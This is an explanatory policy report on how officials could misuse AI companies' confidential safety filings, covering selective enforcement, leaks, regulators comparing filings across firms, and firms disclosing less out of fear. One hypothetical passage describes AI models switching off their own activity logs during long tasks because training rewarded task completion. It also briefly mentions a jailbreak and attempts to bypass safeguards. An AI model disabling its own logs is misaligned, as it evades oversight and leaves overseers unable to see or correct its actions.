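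There is no documented case of an official using a confidential safety filing to threaten a company with nationalization. Hegseth's threat comes closest to nationalization, but it concerned contract terms and did not rely on a filing. Talk of equity stakes came in the same week of June 2026 as the order that set up voluntary reviews of new models. However, Buntz reports no link between them, and Altman had been promoting a stake since 2025. OpenAI may have made its offer partly to avoid something worse, but the pressure it faced was public, and nothing suggests that the offer depended on what the government secretly knew.

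The federal government may soon receive more safety information from AI companies. Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the group was considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted to the State Department during testing. The group's charter also raises the possibility of a legal duty to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, as Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports. Hegseth, a member of the group, and Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, will help recommend what developers must report. Both confronted Anthropic over its contract, and Michael wrote the Pentagon's risk memo on the company.

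## Can officials enforce selectively or leak what they hold?

An agency can fine one developer for a breach and overlook the same breach by another without an act of Congress. Leaking is even easier, because it takes only one official to send a damaging report to a journalist. US law prohibits the worst forms of both abuses, but a company that suspects one will rarely be able to prove it. Nobody has publicly shown that officials have misused an AI company's confidential safety filing in either way. Officials have done similar things with tax and mortgage records, and found it easier to leak information and make accusations than to win cases.

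### Choosing a target from the files

Selective enforcement means applying a rule to one company and not to others in the same position, for reasons unrelated to the rule's purpose. No agency has the staff to pursue every violation, so every agency has to choose its cases. Choosing the most dangerous incident, or the one with the clearest evidence, isn't selective enforcement in this sense.

Suppose four developers each send an agency five incident reports in a year, one of them a few days late. If the agency fines only the developer that criticised the government's AI policy, the fine looks proper because that developer did file late. The agency could also wait until the company was about to sell shares or sign a large contract, since a federal agency generally has five years from a violation to sue for a civil penalty.

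Outsiders would see one violation and one penalty. To show that the agency had been unfair, they would need the incident dates and the other developers' 15 reports, which California's confidentiality rules would keep from them. Even the fined company would have seen only its own five. Most of the people who could compare all 20 reports work for the government, so the public would probably learn of the unfairness only from a whistleblower, an inspector general or a legislative inquiry.

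### What a company would have to prove

A company that knew its rivals had also filed late might ask a court to make the agency pursue them too. The Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* makes that very difficult. Prisoners facing execution by lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Such decisions depend on staff, priorities and the chance of winning, which the Court thought agencies could judge better than courts. A company can overcome the presumption if Congress has specified when the agency must act.

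The company could instead challenge the case against itself as selective. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants charged with crack cocaine offences in Los Angeles claimed that prosecutors had singled them out by race. The Court required evidence of both a discriminatory effect and a discriminatory purpose. To see the government's files, the defendants first had to produce some evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of other races but had not. They offered a study of 24 crack cases that a public defender's office had closed in 1991, all with Black defendants. The Court found the study insufficient because it identified nobody of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but had not. *Armstrong* was a criminal case, but courts have often used a similar test in civil enforcement. Under such a test, an AI company would need evidence from its rivals'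 files before it could get access to them.

A company also can't usually claim that officials targeted it for its race or religion, but *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000) allows a claim by a single victim. When Grace Olech wanted to connect her home to the village water supply, the village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for access, although it had asked other owners for 15 feet. She believed it was punishing her for an earlier lawsuit. The Court let her case go ahead because she alleged that the village had intentionally treated her differently from similar owners without any rational basis.

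However, courts accept almost any plausible reason as a rational basis, and two AI incidents are rarely as alike as two requests for a water pipe. An agency could justify treating two late reports differently by saying that one concerned a more capable model. The Court narrowed these claims further in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), a dispute over a public employee's job. It gave the example of a driver ticketed for speeding, who has no such claim just because the officer didn't ticket other speeding drivers.

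Companies have a better chance in court if officials act against them because of something they said. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services. The gun-rights group alleged that she told the insurer Lloyd's in a private meeting that her department would be less interested in pursuing certain unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if this was true, she had unlawfully used her office to punish the group's views. But in July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

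In the alleged offer to Lloyd's, a regulator who knew of violations would overlook them in return for an unrelated favour. An official could do much the same with a safety filing, and New York has put its new AI office in that regulator's department. But *Vullo* protects speech, so it would help a developer that officials punished for opposing a bill much more than one they pressed for a lower price or earlier access to a model.

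Companies also need evidence of motive. Anthropic won its retaliation claim in California after officials had attacked it publicly, but careful officials would avoid such attacks. A company's own report can also weaken its claim. In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), the Supreme Court held that someone who alleges a retaliatory criminal prosecution must show there was no probable cause for the charges. An incident report that admits a violation could supply that cause. The law is less settled on whether the same rule applies to civil investigations. If it does, a company that reports frankly will find retaliation harder to prove than one that reports little.

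### Leaks, authorised disclosures and threats

The Trade Secrets Act is the main federal law against revealing a company's confidential information. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, protects trade secrets as well as information about a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", its confidential statistics and its finances. A federal employee who learns such information through the job and discloses it without legal authority must be fired and faces a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The law would probably protect most AI incident reports.

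David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, defines a leak in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) as an insider's targeted disclosure to the press of information that law, policy or convention normally keeps confidential. The insider acts outside any formal process and expects to remain anonymous. The definition doesn't specify whether a superior approved the disclosure, but approval matters a great deal under the Trade Secrets Act.

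| Act | Example with an incident report | Trade Secrets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised leak | An official secretly sends the report to a journalist | A crime |
| Authorised disclosure | An agency publishes part of the report under a rule that permits it | Lawful |
| Threat of either | An official remarks that the report may come out if the company refuses a request | Not a violation, because nobody has disclosed anything |

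A threat may break other laws. Federal blackmail law applies to anyone who demands money or another "valuable thing" for keeping quiet about a violation of federal law. A delayed launch or a dropped contract term probably would not count as a valuable thing. An official who threatens an authorised disclosure faces even less legal risk, because the agency could lawfully have published the information.

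The Act has other gaps. It applies to federal officials, not to state employees who receive reports in California, New York or Illinois. Companies cannot sue under it, as the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). They can ask a court to block an agency's planned release, but that does not help after a leak. Only the Justice Department can prosecute, and it seldom does. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from a Syracuse University centre that tracks federal enforcement, listed two prosecutions under the Act for fiscal year 2026.

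Leaks of national security secrets have been just as hard to punish. Pozen counted roughly a dozen criminal cases over leaks to the press in the 96 years after the Espionage Act of 1917, eight of them under President Barack Obama. The usual explanation is that investigators struggle to find the source and that a trial could expose more secrets. Pozen interviewed about two dozen current and former officials, requested agency records, and concluded that senior officials also tolerate leaks because leaks help them govern.

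Pozen argues that tolerating some unapproved leaks helps officials disguise "plants", stories they give to journalists anonymously with their superiors' approval. If the government punished every unapproved leak, readers would know that any anonymous disclosure that went unpunished had official backing. Many disclosures have only partial or unclear approval, and he calls these "pleaks". Leaks also make a secretive government look more trustworthy to Congress and the press. Officials mostly use informal sanctions to control colleagues who go too far.

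Sagar's (2013) reply to Pozen put more weight on legal and technological obstacles, and on the political pressures elected leaders face. The right remedy depends on which account is correct. Better access logs for safety filings should help if investigators simply can't find leakers, but senior officials have little reason to read the logs if they benefit from the leaks.

Pozen studied national security leaks and suggests only that some of his arguments may apply elsewhere. A leak about a company mostly harms the company, so the government has less reason of its own to prevent it. But an AI company has lawyers and political allies who can demand an investigation.

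Some press reports on Claude Fable 5 fit Pozen's description. Unnamed officials told Semafor about the alleged Chinese use of the jailbreak, and readers could not tell whether the officials' superiors had approved the disclosure. The Washington Post's report on Anthropic's list of Mythos users may be the closest known case to a leak of an AI company's confidential disclosure, but the source could have been someone on Anthropic's side.

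### Tax records under Nixon

President Richard Nixon's White House tried to use tax records to start investigations and to embarrass opponents. In August 1971 John Dean, the White House counsel, wrote a memo on how to "use the available federal machinery to screw our political enemies". In September 1972 he gave Johnnie Walters, who ran the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a list of nearly 500 staff and supporters of Nixon's Democratic opponent, George McGovern, and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters locked it in a safe and later gave it to Congress's joint tax committee, whose staff found no evidence that the IRS had treated people more harshly because of it.

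Leaking confidential information had been easier. In 1970 a White House aide obtained confidential IRS material about an investigation involving George Wallace, a likely rival to Nixon, and Wallace's brother Gerald. The aide passed it to Nixon's chief of staff. Details soon appeared in Jack Anderson's newspaper column, a few weeks before the primary for governor of Alabama, which Wallace still won.

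The White House needed an agency's cooperation for the audits, and the agency's leaders refused, but leaking the Wallace material required only the document and a willing columnist. A firewall between safety staff and enforcement staff would therefore do little to stop a leak by an official who can get a copy of the safety information.

In 1974 the House Judiciary Committee included the misuse of tax information in its second article of impeachment, but Nixon resigned before the full House voted. Two years later Congress tightened the confidentiality rules for tax returns. The case is an imperfect guide to AI companies, because most of the targets were individuals and the IRS held records on nearly every working adult. It is also unusually well documented, since investigators had White House memos, sworn testimony and a tax commissioner who had kept the list of targets. A company complaining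 about an ordinary agency is unlikely to have such evidence.

### Mortgage files and the housing agency

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, companies that buy and guarantee a large share of American home loans. It gets tips about suspected fraud from the companies it regulates and can pass those tips to law enforcement, according to The MortgagePoint's *FHFA Seeks Direct Authority to Prosecute Mortgage Fraud* (2026). In 2025 its director, Bill Pulte, urged the Justice Department to prosecute several officials, including New York Attorney General Letitia James, Senator Adam Schiff and Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, over alleged inaccuracies in their mortgage applications.

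Pulte called this a crackdown on mortgage fraud, and a false statement on a loan application can be a crime whoever makes it. But Mother Jones' *Bill Pulte said he was cracking down on fraud* (2026) points out that almost all his targets were Democrats or, in Cook's case, a Democratic appointee. The exception was Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general. The Wall Street Journal reported that Pulte looked into Blanche's mortgages after Blanche criticised his efforts against Democrats.

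The referrals have had little success in court. Prosecutors indicted James, but a judge dismissed the case in November 2025 because the official who brought it had been illegally appointed. A grand jury refused to indict her again in December. Straight Arrow's *Trump’s top housing officials attempts to prosecute NY AG Letitia James again* reports that Pulte later sent prosecutors in Florida and Illinois new allegations about her home insurance applications, and that her lawyer called this a "desperate" act of retaliation. By June 2026 prosecutors had not charged Cook or Schiff. However, President Trump had cited the accusation against Cook as grounds for trying to fire her, which did not require a charge or conviction.

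Pulte's critics could test his fairness because many mortgage documents are public. ProPublica reported in September 2025 that three members of Trump's cabinet had also described more than one home as a primary residence in their mortgages. They denied wrongdoing, and their circumstances may have differed from Cook's or James's. Still, journalists could find similar cases and ask why Pulte had not referred them, which they couldn't do with AI incident reports that are kept confidential.

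It is less clear how much Pulte relied on privileged access. Loan applications are confidential, but deeds and recorded mortgages usually aren't, so he might have found some of the material without using his office. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, has said it is investigating whether he misused his position to get mortgage information on Trump's opponents.

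The Trade Secrets Act names people who act for the FHFA, but it may offer little protection because the agency is allowed to refer suspected fraud. Internal oversight is also vulnerable. In October 2026 Pulte announced deep cuts to the office of the agency's inspector general, which was reportedly investigating him. The office's acting deputy head told Congress that about 40 investigators would lose their jobs. Pulte said the office cost too much compared with similar ones.

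These cases involved individuals and criminal law, whereas an AI developer would more likely face a civil investigation. A large company can also afford a long legal fight. But a company that is selling shares may be just as vulnerable to an accusation that never leads to a case.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face breach. An official confirmed the investigation to Capelouto and Gold (2026) on September 30, 2026, for *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. The inquiry began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so its authority covers a company's safety promises to customers.

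On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena it can use before filing a case. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The requested documents would give the FTC far more to compare with a company's public claims than a four-field incident form would.

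Federal law protects the answers fairly well from the public. They are exempt from public records requests, and the FTC generally can't share them without the company's consent. But congressional committees can obtain them, and so can other federal and state law enforcers that promise confidentiality. The FTC can also use them as evidence in a case. An FTC employee who publishes them without permission can be fined up to $5,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. A company can ask the commission to narrow or withdraw a demand, but the commission normally makes these requests public. None of these rules prevents the FTC from asking for a broad settlement once it has read the documents.

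On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors. An agency spokesperson confirmed the demand to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies. Anthropic's share-sale filing had warned that its views on AI safety could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) also quotes the phrase "disproportionately or selectively targeted" from the filing.

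Curi thought the administration's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the warning. The timing and the choice to name only Anthropic are suspicious, especially after the Pentagon and Fable disputes, but they are weak evidence of selective enforcement. OpenAI got a document demand of similar length on the same day, and both companies had disclosed serious incidents. The warning also proves little, because companies that sell shares list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

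An earlier FTC inquiry covered more companies from the start. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the agency asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and xAI, how their chatbots affect children and teenagers. A shorter first list is understandable in 2026 because those demands gather evidence for possible lawsuits, while the earlier inquiry aimed to study an industry practice. The FTC plans to send demands to more organisations. If Google, Meta or xAI has had similar incidents and never hears from the FTC, there will be stronger evidence of selective enforcement, but outsiders would first have to learn of those incidents.

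No public evidence suggests that the FTC used confidential filings to choose its targets. The incidents that prompted the inquiry were already known, so the agency could have sent the same demands without privileged access. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported on November 4 that the FTC had announced no formal action against either company.

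The risk of selective use may grow because FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and no known firewall separates the two roles. In October the force announced what Curi describes as an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately, though Clayton said that month that the force was still considering one. Whether or not reporting is mandatory, a developer that reports an incident to the force is informing a body partly led by the official who decides whether to investigate that developer.

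## What does a regulator gain by seeing every developer's filings?

An official who reads every developer's filings learns what is normal in the industry and can check one company's claims against another's figures. The companies can't check the official's claims in the same way, because each sees only its own filings.

A single filing can make it harder for a company to refuse a regulator's demand. The company chooses what to put in its own filing, but it doesn't control its rivals' filings, which may show how cheaply they solved the same problem. There is no public evidence that an agency has used such comparisons to press an AI company, but economists have studied the method for decades, and bank supervisors routinely compare companies.

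### Judging one company by the others

The economic theory began with local monopolies such as water companies. If a regulator sets a monopoly's price according to its own costs, the company has little reason to cut them, because lower costs bring a lower price. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed basing each company's price on the costs of identical companies elsewhere. In the simplest version, with n companies whose unit costs are c₁ to cₙ, company i may charge the average cost of the others:

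pᵢ = (c₁ + … + cₙ − cᵢ) / (n − 1)

The regulator also pays each company the average amount that the others spent on reducing costs. A company's actions don't affect its own price or payment, so it keeps every dollar it saves and cuts costs as far as is worthwhile. The regulator doesn't need to understand how the companies operate. Shleifer noted that Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, pays hospitals in a very similar way, with prices based on groups of diagnoses.

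A regulator can use the same method to check what companies tell it. Suppose an agency asks three developers what a new safeguard would cost them (the numbers are invented):

| Developer | Its own figure | Mean of the other two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40m | $80m | $40m below |
| B | $60m | $70m | $10m below |
| C | $100m | $50m | $50m above |

If the agency had only C's filing, it would have little basis for disputing the $100 million. With all three filings, it can ask C to justify the extra $50 million, and C could not have avoided that question by writing less about itself. If C has no good answer, it will struggle to argue that the safeguard is too expensive to require.

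C's high figure may be justified. If C has twice as many users as either rival, and the cost rises in proportion, the right yardstick is $100 million. Shleifer's scheme can allow for such differences, but only if the regulator can observe them. C's high figure also raises the yardsticks for its rivals, which gives them more room to exaggerate. If C had reported $50 million, A's yardstick would have been $55 million instead of $80 million.

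### Telling one company what its rivals have done

Officials who see every filing can also make claims about rivals that a company cannot verify. Suppose an agency asks a developer to hold back its next model for two months and says its rivals have agreed to do the same. If this is true, the delay will hurt the developer much less, and refusing will be riskier because officials can concentrate on the one company that refused.

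| Developer's expected loss | Rivals have agreed | Rivals have refused |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees | $30m | $120m |
| It refuses | $80m | $20m |

With these invented numbers, the developer should agree only if it thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that its rivals have agreed. If it starts by thinking the chance is one in two, agreeing would cost it $75 million on average and refusing would cost it $50 million, so it refuses.

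Now an official tells the developer that its rivals have already agreed. Officials have a reason to say this even if it is false, so the developer raises its estimate only to 60 percent and still refuses. The official then mentions a rival's planned launch week, which matches a rumour the developer has heard, and the developer raises its estimate to 80 percent. Agreeing now costs it $48 million on average and refusing costs $68 million, so it agrees. By the counterfactual test, the rival's filing produced this concession, because the developer had refused when it heard only the claim. But the launch week proved only that the official had read the filing, and the rival may not have agreed.

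An agency could falsely tell each of the three developers that the other two had given in. If each believed it and gave in too, the claim would be true by the time anyone checked. The developers could check with one another first, but discussing launch plans with competitors would raise antitrust concerns. The agency's reputation is probably a better safeguard. The same few companies deal with the same officials repeatedly, and OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke publicly about their dealings with the government in June, so officials who lied would run a serious risk of exposure.

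### How bank supervisors compare banks

The US Federal Reserve compares the country's largest banks every year, mainly through horizontal examinations. Its *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle* explains that in these examinations, examiners study the same subject at two or more banks. They write their questions in advance, request documents from each bank, meet its managers and test its transactions. Experienced supervisors then challenge the findings, often by comparing them with similar problems at other banks. In examinations covered by the *Large Financial Institution (LFI) Supervision Operating Manual* (2022), such as a recurring review of banks' capital planning, supervisors discuss the results for each bank and for the whole group. Examiners who disagree must put their views on record.

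Each bank gets a confidential letter with the findings about it, and later its ratings for capital, liquidity and governance, but it does not get its rivals' letters. The Fed generally publishes formal enforcement orders, but it keeps some agreements private because publishing them would reveal a bank's ratings. In its stress tests, the Fed estimates how much each of the largest banks would lose in the same hypothetical recession and publishes the results for each bank, so investors and rivals can compare them too.

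By comparing banks, supervisors gain influence over standards as well as over individual banks. In *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017) explain that supervisors base their idea of sound practice partly on what they see across banks, and that what they learn can lead to new rules. If several banks adopt a method, supervisors could therefore come to expect it of the others before any rule requires it. Banks can appeal important findings, whereas AI developers have no such protection when an agency makes an informal request.

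Banks have to act on the findings. A bank's own auditors first decide whether it has fixed a problem, then examiners check. If the problem remains, the bank must submit a new plan and may face enforcement. But Eisenbach and colleagues, who all worked at the New York Fed, described this system without assessing whether it achieves its aims. Their account is better evidence that officials can compare large, complicated companies than that doing so makes them safer.

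The public also can't easily judge how fairly supervisors use their private findings. Retail Banker International reports that the Fed was preparing to withdraw some of its earlier confidential warnings to banks. Outsiders who never saw the warnings can't tell whether the Fed was correcting excessive demands or excusing weak banks.

### China's algorithm registry

Chinese regulators have collected AI companies' self-assessments since 2022, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, began requiring companies to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. The entries it published that August contained very little detail. For example, the entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, described an algorithm that adds up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplies the total by a measure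 of interaction.

China's algorithm registry gives the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), considerably more information than it gives the public. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) found from the registry's user manual that companies must name each dataset they used for training and upload a non-public security self-assessment. They upload a separate document for public disclosure, according to Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*. The CAC does not appear to get the code. It may also struggle to understand what it receives, since ByteDance employees reportedly had to explain their algorithms to its officials with metaphors and simple language. Sheehan and Du still thought the filings were useful to the regulator, because even a rough picture of the main algorithms would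 help it decide what else to ask for.

The CAC later added a stricter process for generative AI services open to the public. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous account by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers, reports that companies submit their blocked keywords and test questions and give officials accounts to test a model before launch. Officials can send the model back for several rounds of further training. By August 2024, 190 models had passed. The regulator can compare companies' keyword lists, but it publishes only successful filings, so a company that has to block more words can't see whether a rival passed with a shorter list.

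Neither Sheehan and Du nor Bit Wise describes a case in which the CAC used one company's filing to bargain with another. The CAC has less need to bargain, since it can keep a model offline until it is satisfied. The lawyers also expected its tests to focus on controlling content, so its comparisons may reveal more about which companies censor effectively than about which models are dangerous.

### Why AI filings are hard to compare

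Banks report their capital under common accounting rules, but AI developers describe incidents and internal risks in their own words. In the safeguard example, A might have counted only computing power, while C included staff time and lost sales. If so, the agency would be asking C to explain a difference in how the two developers counted.

Different thresholds add to the problem. The European computing threshold is lower than the American states', so European officials may receive reports on models that state officials never hear about. Developers can also disagree in good faith about whether an incident meets the states' definition of deception, and one developer may file the most reports only because it has the best monitoring.

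There are also few frontier developers, so one unusual figure can distort an average, and an agency may be unable to show its evidence without revealing a secret. For example, if the agency tells developer C that its two rivals, A and B, spend an average of $50 million, and C knows that A spends $40 million, C can work out that B spends $60 million.

Companies could also coordinate their answers. If A and B had both reported $100 million as well, C would have had nothing to explain. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) models two identical companies that repeatedly face the same regulator, and finds that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards the one that tells the truth. An AI agency might reward honest companies with faster reviews. Companies could also give similar answers without conspiring. The common evaluation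 standard planned after the Fable dispute would make results easier to compare, but drafting it would give companies a chance to settle how they describe awkward results.

Comparison can discourage safety work too. Suppose A invents a cheaper safeguard and shares it. Its rivals' costs fall, so the agency holds A to a stricter standard. *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition* (Sobel 1999) showed that such comparisons may discourage worthwhile investment and that it can be best to limit what a regulator knows. But a regulator that sees only one company faces the ratchet effect, in which a company that admits to low costs can expect tougher demands later. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* argues that competition between companies can make regulators more effective as well as making their job easier. If next year's demand on C depends mainly on what A and B report, C has less to lose by being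 honest.

In the United States, no single agency sees everything. The June order gives tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). State agencies receive the incident reports, and the Federal Trade Commission has demanded its own documents. Access to models is also uneven. CISA, which helps defend power grids and other critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Dividing information among agencies makes it harder for officials to play companies off against one another, but it can also leave a company negotiating with several agencies that want different things.

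### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI tests models from several developers, so it could compare them better than most agencies could. It has little money to do so. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* puts its budget at $10 million a year, while Axios and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* both put it at $15 million.

The difference comes from a loan. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2026. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. IFP added half the loan to the appropriation to get $15 million, and the Axios figure comes from that calculation. AP apparently left the loan out, which would also explain why it reported that CAISI's British counterpart has about eight times CAISI's budget,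 while Transformer reported almost six times. The two comparisons roughly agree, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million. The loan covered only the period to September 30, 2026, so $15 million is not a permanent yearly budget.

Either amount is small for the work CAISI has to do. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it, and Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors legislation to write CAISI into law, said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, as FedScoop reports. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing or anything else. Together they would work roughly 86,000 hours a year. In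 2018 the Fed spent an average of more than 55,000 hours on each of the most important banks, according to its *Supervisory Developments*.

CAISI's technical staff are highly regarded, but their findings don't necessarily reach decision-makers. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Fable days before the government restricted it, and that the results had little influence. In their published accounts of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none, although CAISI may have reported some privately. CAISI has not had a permanent director for months.

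### Shared failures and lagging companies

Officials at an understaffed agency can still bluff, since one person with two filings can do it. They will have much more trouble finding technical problems across companies, and finding these problems is the main public benefit of letting one agency see all the filings.

A regulator that sees every developer's filings can tell when one company is falling behind. If four developers repair a reported jailbreak within a week and a fifth takes two months, the delay may not stand out in the fifth developer's filings alone. The regulator can also tell when a worrying capability is not unique to one company's model. After the government restricted Fable, Anthropic itself had to show that other companies' models could find the same software flaws. An agency that already had comparable test results for those models could have checked this before it acted.

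Some dangers are almost impossible to recognise from inside one company. Suppose three developers each report that a model switched off its own activity log during a long task, and each treats the event as a one-off and retrains its model. An agency with all three reports could notice that the developers had used similar training exercises, which rewarded models for finishing tasks and never penalised them for disabling the log. It could then warn every other developer that uses the same method, including those whose models haven't yet disabled a log or have done so undetected.

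## Do companies report less when they fear how reports will be used?

A regulator can tell that three developers share a fault only if all three report it. Each has a reason to hold back if it expects officials to leak the report or use it in a lawsuit or contract dispute. In other fields, companies that feared how an authority would use their information have changed what they wrote down, sometimes without changing their behavior. The evidence about AI developers is much thinner and consists mostly of argument and analogy.

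### The ratchet effect

Economists first studied this problem in planned economies. A factory that beat its target one year got a higher target the next, so its managers had a reason to hold output down. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analysed how a firm weighs a bigger reward now against harder targets later. He assumed the planner had fixed in advance how it would revise the targets. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, dropped that assumption as unrealistic.

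Their model has one planner, one firm and two periods. The firm is either productive or unproductive, and only the firm knows which. The planner offers a payment scheme, sees how much the firm produces, then writes a new scheme for the second period. A productive firm that produces a lot at first gives itself away, and the planner's next scheme leaves it with no surplus. If it copies the output of an unproductive firm, it earns less now but more later. It will reliably reveal itself only if

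A ≥ δR

where A is the profit it loses now by hiding, R is the extra profit it would make later if the planner took it for unproductive, and δ is the weight it gives to later profit. If A is low enough, a productive firm always hides. In between, it hides some of the time.

The planner can raise A by paying more for output in the first period, but this is expensive. In a worked example in the 1983 version of the paper by Freixas and colleagues, the first-period bonus must be at least √(δH / (H − L)) times what a unit of output is worth to the planner, where H and L are the two productivity levels. If δ is 0.9 and a productive firm is twice as productive as an unproductive one, the planner must pay about 1.34 times the value of the output. If the firm is only 25 percent more productive, the planner must pay about 2.12 times the value. The planner may then prefer not to find out how productive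 the firm is. In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1985), Laffont and Tirole found that no first-period scheme could fully separate the different types of firm in a related model.

An AI agency can have the same problem even though it doesn't set output targets. Suppose a developer has found a way to repair jailbreaks within a week. If it tells the agency, the agency will expect one-week repairs from then on, which would cost the developer $30 million next year. With δ at 0.9, that is equivalent to a cost of $27 million today. Unless reporting brings the developer at least $27 million in benefits now, such as a faster review of its next model, it is better off not telling the agency.

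The firm in the economic model hides good news, whereas an AI developer will often want to hide bad news, such as a safeguard that failed. A dangerous new capability is both, because it makes the AI model more valuable and gives officials a reason to restrict it. In each case the company would disclose more if it trusted the government not to use the information against it later. Legislators can try to build that trust by barring the government from using reports to penalize the companies that file them.

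### How a developer could report less

The simplest way for a developer to keep information from officials without lying is to run fewer tests, because the state laws require summaries only of assessments that a company has actually made. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, written when President Biden's reporting order was still in force, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warned that a legal duty to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously. This would be worse than a badly written report, because the developer wouldn't learn of the danger either.

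A developer could also run the tests and describe them vaguely. Wei and Heim (2026) reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and found an example in carmaking. The federal road-safety regulator had been unclear about which documents on defects it wanted. Manufacturers denied that defects existed, answered requests in confusing language and claimed that the problems were unrelated to safety. One of them later recalled vehicles for the fault the regulator had identified.

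Companies can read the word "incident" narrowly too. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent, according to research by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite. Developers could read the deception clause in the state AI laws in a similar way, because they are the first to judge whether catastrophic risk has "materially" increased.

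If a company's lawyers direct an investigation, attorney-client privilege may also keep some of the findings from officials. Companies have good reasons to call their lawyers after a serious incident, so this alone isn't suspicious. But staff may also avoid writing findings down. Wei and Heim note that firms may deliberately keep less documentation if they fear that it will turn up in litigation. Engineers who join the company later can't learn from a failure that colleagues discussed only in a meeting.

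### What firms did when they had to show the taxman their doubts

The best measurements come from corporate tax. Since 2007, American companies have had to disclose in their public accounts how much they have set aside in case a tax authority rejects a deduction or credit they claimed. This reserve is a single figure for all countries, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can learn little from it about any particular claim. In 2010 the IRS introduced Schedule UTP, a confidential form on which companies with at least $100 million in assets had to describe each uncertain federal claim for which they held a reserve. They didn't have to give the amounts and, with few exceptions, they didn't have to disclose claims for which they held no reserve.

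Towery (2017), in *Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting*, used confidential tax returns to find out how companies responded. Earlier researchers had seen reserves fall after 2010 but couldn't tell whether companies had given up doubtful claims or had kept the claims and stopped reserving for them. Towery found that reserves fell while companies claimed just as many tax benefits as before, and concluded that some had changed their accounting to avoid the form. The cuts in reserves came mainly from multinationals and from companies that had held large reserves.

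Towery compared companies before and after 2010, and large companies with smaller ones that did not yet have to file. An early version of the study, presented in the IRS's *Tax Uncertainty and Corporation Compliance* (2014), covered 5,121 firm-years from 2007 to 2011. If large companies had given up doubtful claims, their federal tax payments should have risen compared with those of smaller companies, but her measure of those payments fell slightly. Matt Smith of the Treasury, who commented on the paper, asked whether companies had become more aggressive or whether smaller reserves had mechanically changed the income figure she used.

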